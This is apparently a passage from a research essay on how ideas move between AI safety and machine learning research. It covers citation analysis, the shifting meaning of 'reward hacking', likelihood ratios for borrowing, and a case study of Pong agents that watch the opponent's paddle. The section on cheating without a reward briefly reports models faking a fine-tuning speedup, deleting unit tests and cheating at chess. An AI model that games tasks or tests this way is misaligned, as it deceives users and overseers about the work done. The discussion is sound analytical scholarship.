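A deliberate citation can also mislead. Geirhos and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* once, and Shah and colleagues cite it twice. The three citations serve different purposes.

| Where the citation appears | What it supports | Does the argument use the cited idea? |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues, on agents | The term "reward hacking" | As a name for a further kind of shortcut |
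| Shah and colleagues, opening sentence | Growing concern about catastrophic risk | No. It gives a reason to care about the subject. |
| Shah and colleagues, related work | The problem of distributional shift | Briefly, as a broader category that includes goal misgeneralization |

None of these citations is to the source of the paper's main idea. Shah and colleagues cite the agenda alongside two books in their opening sentence. They credit Hubinger and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues with the idea that a system can learn the wrong goal even when the specification is correct. A citation index would still record two papers on generalization that cite an alignment agenda.

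Two papers are far too few to estimate how often citations of the agenda are incidental, and both are unusually broad.

Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs would be a good place to look for passing citations, since robustness to distributional shift is one of the agenda's five problems. A detection paper could cite the agenda in its first paragraph to explain why the subject matters, then present a statistical method developed independently of it. If many papers did this, the agenda would appear to be the source of a family of methods.

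Reading a sample of the citing papers would help, though a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose that 200 papers on detection cite the agenda, and that five of 20 chosen at random use an idea from it. The best estimate is that 50 of the 200 do, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 49 per cent, or 17 to 98 papers. Whoever reads the sample also has to decide beforehand what counts as use, because taking a problem from the agenda is different from taking a method.

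### "Alignment" as an ordinary word

In their conclusion, Geirhos and colleagues write that reducing shortcuts will improve the "alignment between learned and intended solutions". The sentence cites nobody, and "alignment" is also an ordinary word for agreement between two things. Someone counting papers by keyword could still easily take the word as a sign that alignment research had influenced the paper.

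The paper uses "aligned" at least three more times, mostly to mean agreement with people. It describes image classifiers that resist deliberate attacks as "somewhat more aligned with humans". It also notes that designers don't always want a system to match the human decision rule, because in medicine they may hope it does better than people. A system could therefore be less aligned with humans in this sense but closer to what its designers intended, which is the sense that matters in alignment research.

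The phrase in the conclusion is harder to dismiss than these, because alignment researchers worry about just such a mismatch between what a system learned and what its designers intended. A keyword count would correctly put the sentence near that topic, but the match shows only a shared concern. Some matches don't show even that. A full-text search for words that begin with "align" would also find Lehman and colleagues' passage on geology, where a program scored guesses about underground rock partly by how well seismic waves "align".

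### Cheating without a reward

People who use "reward hacking" as a technical term disagree about its meaning. It traditionally refers to an agent that exploits the reward used to train it. Many writers now also apply it to language models that cheat on a task while in use, even when there is no evidence that training rewarded the cheating. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post, calls the first "misspecified-reward exploitation" and the second "task gaming".

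Identifying misspecified-reward exploitation requires knowing the model, the reward $R$ that developers trained it on and, as far as anyone can define it, the true reward $R'$. The model must score well on $R$ through a strategy that the developers didn't want $R$ to reward. Task gaming can be identified from the behaviour alone. For example, METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, o1-preview changed the script to copy the reference model and add a little random noise, which made it look as if fine-tuning had taken place.

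Exploiting a misspecified reward and cheating on a task often occur together, for instance when training rewards a model for passing tests and it learns to tamper with them. But either can occur without the other. A model that learns to flatter people because its reward model overrates flattery is exploiting a misspecified reward, but it need not be cheating on any task in its prompt. As evidence that cheating can arise without a misspecified reward, the post cites experiments in which training on documents about reward hacking led models to cheat, and others in which models learned to cheat although every training label was correct. Its author also repeats a speculation that sound training might make a model so persistent that it cheats when it can't succeed honestly.

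If a faulty reward taught a model to cheat, developers can repair the reward or the training environment. That repair may not help if the cheating has another cause, and they may instead need to train the model to report when it can't complete a task.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* acknowledges that Steven Byrnes had already objected to the wider use of the term. Byrnes points out that the circling boat did earn a high reward. But when OpenAI's o3 model deletes a unit test (a small automatic check on a piece of code) while working for a user, it is hard to say what objective it scores highly on. The user didn't want cheating, and deleting a test does not satisfy a request to debug the code. If the user has also forbidden cheating, "specification gaming" seems wrong too.

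One reply is that an evaluation can supply the missing objective. If a model gets a high mark by tampering with the evaluator's test file, it has gamed that mark, whether or not anybody uses the mark for training. Suppose a developer builds a test environment for a friend, and a model scores highly in it by unwanted means. It would be odd for the developer to have to ask whether the friend had trained on the scores before saying what the model did. The person who made this reply was less sure about ordinary use, where there may be no score, and agreed that a model that edits tests without fooling the user is not gaming a specification.

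The reply is convincing about evaluations, and Byrnes is convincing about what a name can imply. A model that cheats in an evaluation has exploited that evaluation's score, but it may not have earned reward for a similar exploit in training. Calling the cheating "reward hacking" encourages readers to assume that it did. The person who replied to Byrnes was eventually inclined to use "specification gaming" for both cases and "reward hacking" mainly for training. The forum post also favors reserving "reward hacking" for training rewards, but it treats the two terms as interchangeable, so people who agree about "reward hacking" can still disagree about "specification gaming".

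This makes counts of the term hard to interpret. Suppose 100 papers mention reward hacking in 2020, all about training rewards, and 400 mention it in 2026, of which 120 are about training rewards, 230 about cheating on tasks and 50 about both. The count has quadrupled, but the number of papers about training rewards has risen only from 100 to 170. The other 230 papers may cite the boat and Lego block examples for the definition without examining a training reward.

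The forum post describes a paper of roughly this kind. The paper explains specification gaming with examples of misspecified training rewards, then shows that language models cheat at chess, but it neither trains a model nor analyses how one was trained. According to the post, the paper does nothing wrong or unusual. Still, someone tracing its citations would see research on training rewards leading to a finding about chess. The paper took a name and some examples from the older research, but its chess result does not show that the older explanation holds for these models.

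### What a name can still do

Names and passing citations do have some influence. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers mostly passed on stories of programs exploiting bugs by word of mouth, because such a program looks like an obstacle to an experiment rather than a result. They fixed the bug and moved on. A shared heading gave them a reason to write the stories down and made it possible to see how often this happened.

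Krakovna has described a similar effect of the specification gaming list. People shown a single example tended to reply that the designer could simply close the loophole. With 50 examples, it was easier to see that closing loopholes one at a time would not be enough. This is her impression, not a measurement, but it plausibly explains how old results can change minds under a new name. The researchers who first reported those results also had influence this way, even if they had never thought about AI safety.

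Using a name for a failure can also bring researchers new evidence of it. The agent that followed its partner into repeated penalties came from a project on cultural transmission, meaning learning by watching others. Its creators already knew that it tended to follow bad partners and had suggested training it with a wider variety of partners. Shah and colleagues thank Ed Hughes, a co-author of that project, for alerting them to the agent as an example of goal misgeneralization. The term helped Hughes see that researchers on another project would want to know about a fault his own team had already found.

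Passing citations can have a similar effect. A researcher might read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, decide to work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, and then build a method entirely from older statistical techniques. The researcher might cite the agenda in only one sentence of the finished paper, as motivation. The method would not have come from alignment research, but alignment research would still have influenced the paper, because without the agenda the researcher might have chosen another problem.

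## How can a borrowed idea be told from a rediscovered one?

The best evidence of borrowing is a detail that two groups would rarely think of separately, combined with signs that the later group knew the earlier work. A similar idea or an earlier date is much weaker evidence. Both kinds of evidence appear in recent research on agents that play the video game Pong by watching the wrong paddle. The group that studied these agents most closely acknowledged taking its vocabulary from earlier work but probably rediscovered the finding independently.

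### Six steps

The steps below apply when an earlier and a later work seem to contain the same idea. They are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and an early step sometimes answers the question.

1. Compare the definitions and ignore the names. If a case satisfies one definition but not the other, the works may have less in common than they seemed to, and there may be no borrowing to explain. The danger is a description so loose that everything matches. "It succeeds for the wrong reason" fits nearly every failure that either community has named.
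2. Find the earliest date of each work, counting drafts, talks and forum posts. Nobody can borrow from work that does not exist yet, so a date can rule borrowing out. It can't establish borrowing, because researchers never read most earlier work. Dates also mislead when a draft circulated privately, or when authors revise a preprint that keeps its original date.
3. Look for exposure. A shared author, a name in the acknowledgements or a talk at the right laboratory shows that the later group could have known about the earlier work. In a small field nearly any two groups have some link of this kind, so finding one after a long search means little. Finding none also means little, since people can read a paper without leaving a trace.
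4. Read what each citation is for. "We follow the experiment of" amounts to an admission of borrowing, whereas a citation in a list of motivations may show only that the authors had heard of a paper. A missing citation is ambiguous, because authors forget sources, run out of space or honestly don't know of them.
5. Look for specific details in common, such as an unusual environment, an odd formalism or a repeated mistake. The maze with cheese in one corner, which Langosco and colleagues credit to a forum post, is a detail of this kind. A shared detail can be very strong evidence, but both groups may have taken it from a third.
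6. Ask the authors. They may have emails, notebooks or dated code that nobody else has seen. But memories change, credit is at stake, and people can forget where they met an idea and sincerely believe it was their own. It is better to ask how they came to try something before naming the earlier paper, because the name may shape what they remember.

### What an odd detail is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Here it is

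$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{borrowed})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{rediscovered})}.$$

Multiplying the odds of borrowing by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the later paper borrowed from the earlier one, or odds of 1 to 4. The probabilities in the table are invented too, and each row starts again from 20 per cent.

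| Evidence | Probability if borrowed | Probability if rediscovered | Likelihood ratio | New chance of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same general idea | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% |
| Same odd detail | 30% | 0.5% | 60 | 94% |
| No odd detail in common | 70% | 99.5% | 0.7 | 15% |
| Same detail, which a popular benchmark supplies | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |

Borrowers nearly always share the general idea, but so do most people who study the same failure on their own, so it is weak evidence of borrowing. A shared odd detail is far better evidence, because people who had never seen the earlier paper would almost never produce it. The absence of such a detail is hardly evidence against borrowing, since borrowers usually change the set-up to suit their own purposes and often lose the detail when they do.

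The last row of the table matters a great deal in machine learning because thousands of researchers use the same few benchmarks. A detail that looks very specific to an outsider may be one that everyone who uses the benchmark runs into.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a tracer can roughly estimate the one for rediscovery by counting how many papers that clearly had no contact with the earlier work contain the detail. The details that did not match also need counting, because if someone compares 50 unrelated details, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of matching by accident, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one will match. Two matches are also weaker evidence than the product of their ratios if one makes the other likely, as when papers that share an unusual maze probably share its walls too.

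### Searching by meaning

All six steps assume that somebody has already noticed the two works. Text embeddings can help with that. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a passage, and passages with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

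Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that a paper on shortcut learning has the embedding (3, 4), one on goal misgeneralization has (4, 3), and one on the alignment of DNA sequences has (4, −3). The papers on shortcuts and goal misgeneralization have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The papers on goal misgeneralization and DNA have a similarity of only 7/25, or 0.28, though a keyword search could easily pair them by mistake because both may use the word "alignment" often.

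Psychologists have used embeddings to look for jingle and jangle problems in their own field. Wulff and Mata (2025) computed embeddings for thousands of questionnaire items, for the hundreds of scales that group them and for the labels of the traits the scales are meant to measure. Two scales with different labels but close embeddings should indicate a jangle, and two with the same label but distant embeddings a jingle. Wulff and Mata report that embeddings can detect these fallacies automatically, predict how measures relate in practice and suggest a simpler set of categories, but their abstract gives no accuracy figure for the detection. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* proposes using large language models in a similar way, to map overlapping concepts in psychology and define them more clearly.

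Neither work tests the method on AI papers, and success in psychology may not carry over. Psychologists can check a suspected jangle against people's test scores, which papers about machine learning failures don't have. Someone would have to read samples of both the pairs that the embeddings matched and the pairs they didn't, and judge whether the definitions agree.

Embeddings may also miss small differences in wording that change the meaning. Definitions of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization both include a system, an objective and an unintended result. They differ mainly in whether the score stays high, so an embedding could place them very close together.

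Even a perfect match would show only that two texts have similar content. The similarity of $u$ to $v$ equals that of $v$ to $u$, so it can't show who borrowed from whom. It also can't show whether anyone borrowed at all, because texts by two groups who rediscovered the same thing and described it well would get a high score too. Embeddings are therefore useful for listing candidates, which can then be sorted using the six steps.

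### Agents that watch the wrong paddle

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Researchers often train agents on the Atari version, where the computer's paddle follows the height of the ball. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by looking at its opponent's.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions people can read as a tree of simple rules about concepts such as the distance between two objects. On Pong, the rules relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. In 100,000 frames of a game played by a random agent, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6 per cent correlated. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle a more reliable signal. When the researchers made the opponent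 invisible but left it in play, both their readable agents and ordinary neural networks dropped to the level of random play.

Delfosse and colleagues call this both "goal misalignment" and "shortcut learning". "Shortcut" fits well by the definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, since the opponent's height is irrelevant to the intended way of finding the ball. An agent also doesn't need to know that height, because once the researchers removed the opponent from their agent's input, it learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible.

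The term "goal misgeneralization" fits less closely. Langosco and colleagues apply it only when an agent acts as though it were pursuing some other goal. A Pong agent that misses the ball might be trying to stay level with the other paddle, or it might still be trying to hit the ball but have lost its means of locating it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent as using the other paddle to estimate the ball's height, which sounds more like faulty perception than a different goal.

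A further test does not settle this. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) altered the game so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Agents trained on the ordinary game won it by 16.0 points on average but lost the altered one by 12.6. Agents trained on the altered version won it by 18.1, so it was winnable. But random play lost by 20.1 and the human testers lost by 12.2, so the first agents kept some skill and did about as well as people. To show that they had the wrong goal, someone would have to check whether they lined up with the motionless paddle, which can't be determined from an average score.

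The papers also relate the terms differently. Delfosse and colleagues present misalignment as the reinforcement learning form of shortcut learning. *HackAtari* treats "goal misgeneralization" as reinforcement learning's name for shortcut learning, while Blüml and colleagues explain misaligned policies as ones that rely on shortcuts. *HackAtari* cites the 2021 paper by Koch and colleagues for "goal misgeneralization", although that version used a different name for the failure. The definitions agree, but someone tracing the idea by matching words would think the citation was a mistake.

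#### Where the vocabulary came from

Delfosse and colleagues clearly borrowed the general framework of their Pong paper. They cite Geirhos and colleagues for shortcut learning and Koch and colleagues for the idea of a side-goal that coincides with the real one during training. In an appendix, they describe the CoinRun experiment as an earlier case of the same problem. These citations support the paper's central concept, unlike its citation of *AI safety via debate*, which accompanies a general remark that reward signals are hard to design.

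The Pong paper, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks*, has other links to research on shortcuts. It comes from the same group at the Technical University of Darmstadt as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. David Steinmann, who led the work on that survey, had already written a paper on concept bottlenecks with two of the Pong paper's authors.

The Pong preprint dates from January 2024, but its current text cites *HackAtari*, which appeared that June, so the text must have been revised later. Finding out which vocabulary the researchers used first would require comparing the versions.

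#### Where the finding came from

The Pong problem that Delfosse and colleagues describe as "previously unknown" was in print by December 2021. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Neuwirth and Riley (2021) wrote their own version of Pong to train an agent that could play against visitors to an exhibit. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often beat it after about 6,000 rounds of training. Against a person, or an opponent that tracked the ball only some of the time, the same agents did no better than random play. Neuwirth and Riley suggested that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was. They also noted that the Atari opponent tracks the ball constantly, another fact that Delfosse and colleagues call previously unknown.

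The later paper has much better evidence for this explanation. Hiding the paddle changes only what the agent can see, whereas a human opponent differs from a computer one in many ways, any of which might confuse an agent. But the central idea is the same in both papers, and the later one could have borrowed it from the earlier one.

No other evidence suggests borrowing. The papers have no authors in common, and everyone Delfosse and colleagues thank by name helped with code or early contributions. Their reference list omits Neuwirth and Riley. The 2021 paper would have been hard to find, because it uses neither "shortcut" nor "misalignment" and its title and abstract are about building an agent and a display. The finding takes up a few sentences in a section on opponents. Even an embedding search would probably miss it unless it covered individual passages as well as abstracts.

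Neuwirth and Riley's inconsistent opponent and the opponent in the altered game from *HackAtari* both track the ball as it approaches and stop tracking it once it moves away. The first then moves at random, while the second stands still. This shared detail follows from the rules of Pong, so its likelihood ratio is probably not much above 1. An opponent has to follow the approaching ball to return it, so anyone who wants to break the link between ball and paddle, and still have a proper game, has to do so while the ball is moving away.

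The two groups also reached the finding in different ways. Neuwirth and Riley noticed that their agent could not play against people, while Delfosse and colleagues found the dependence by reading their agent's decision rules. This makes rediscovery more plausible, although a group that had borrowed the idea could also have found a new way to demonstrate it.

#### Near matches

Two older Pong papers contain ideas that resemble the one in the Darmstadt work. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) concluded that a Pong agent had "overfit to the particular opponent". They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect an agent's decisions. Before a decisive shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that worked because the game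 is predictable, which is a different fault from watching the opponent.

Their inference may be wrong. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists it among claims about saliency maps that were presented without an experiment. Delfosse and colleagues later found that similar maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the maps gave no hint that their agents would fail without a visible opponent. But even if the earlier agent was following its opponent, the paper describing it did not report this, so readers could not have borrowed the idea from it.

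*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) also found that agents overfit to the built-in opponent, by learning to aim at places it could not reach. This concerns where an agent sends the ball, whereas the paddle problem concerns how it finds the ball. The paper also used a different remedy, training agents against earlier versions of themselves to give them more varied opponents, while Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from view.

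He and colleagues call the decisive shot a "kill shot", in quotation marks, as Greydanus and colleagues do, but do not cite them. The shared phrase could be a sign of borrowing, but it is also an ordinary term in racket sports for a shot that ends the rally, so it does not show whether the idea was borrowed or rediscovered.

A match with later work can also be misleading. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses how an agent can learn from recordings of a demonstrator playing Pong, despite seeing less of the game than the demonstrator does. The demonstrator keeps checking the opponent's paddle and the scoreboard, neither of which it needs. An embedding might well place this passage beside the Darmstadt papers, even though it concerns a different problem.

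By contrast, *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) borrows openly. It uses both altered versions of Pong, credits Delfosse and colleagues, and explains that its hidden-opponent test follows their experiment. Blüml and colleagues also credit them with the Pong finding, and extend the tests to about 30 altered versions of 17 games. Every kind of agent they tested did worse overall on the altered games. This is good evidence that the problem goes beyond Pong, but Blüml and Kristian Kersting had also worked on *HackAtari*, so the papers should not count as confirmations from separate groups.

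#### The verdict

| Claim | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Darmstadt group took its terms and general idea from research on shortcuts and alignment. | Citations for the central concept | Documented |
| The 2025 papers on attention and human intelligence drew on the group's Pong work. | Explicit credit | Documented |
| The group rediscovered what Neuwirth and Riley had found. | A different route, no known contact, and shared details that the game itself explains | Probable |
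| He and colleagues took "kill shot" from Greydanus and colleagues. | The same phrase, without a citation | Open |
| The group took the paddle finding from Greydanus or He and their colleagues. | Those papers describe different faults | Unsupported |

New evidence could change the third verdict more easily than the others. The Darmstadt group has published its code, so the dates of changes to it might show when the group added the hidden-opponent test, though probably not what prompted it. An old email or note that mentioned Neuwirth and Riley would be strong evidence of borrowing. A statement from the group that it had not read them would add only a little to the case for rediscovery, because "previously unknown" already implies this.
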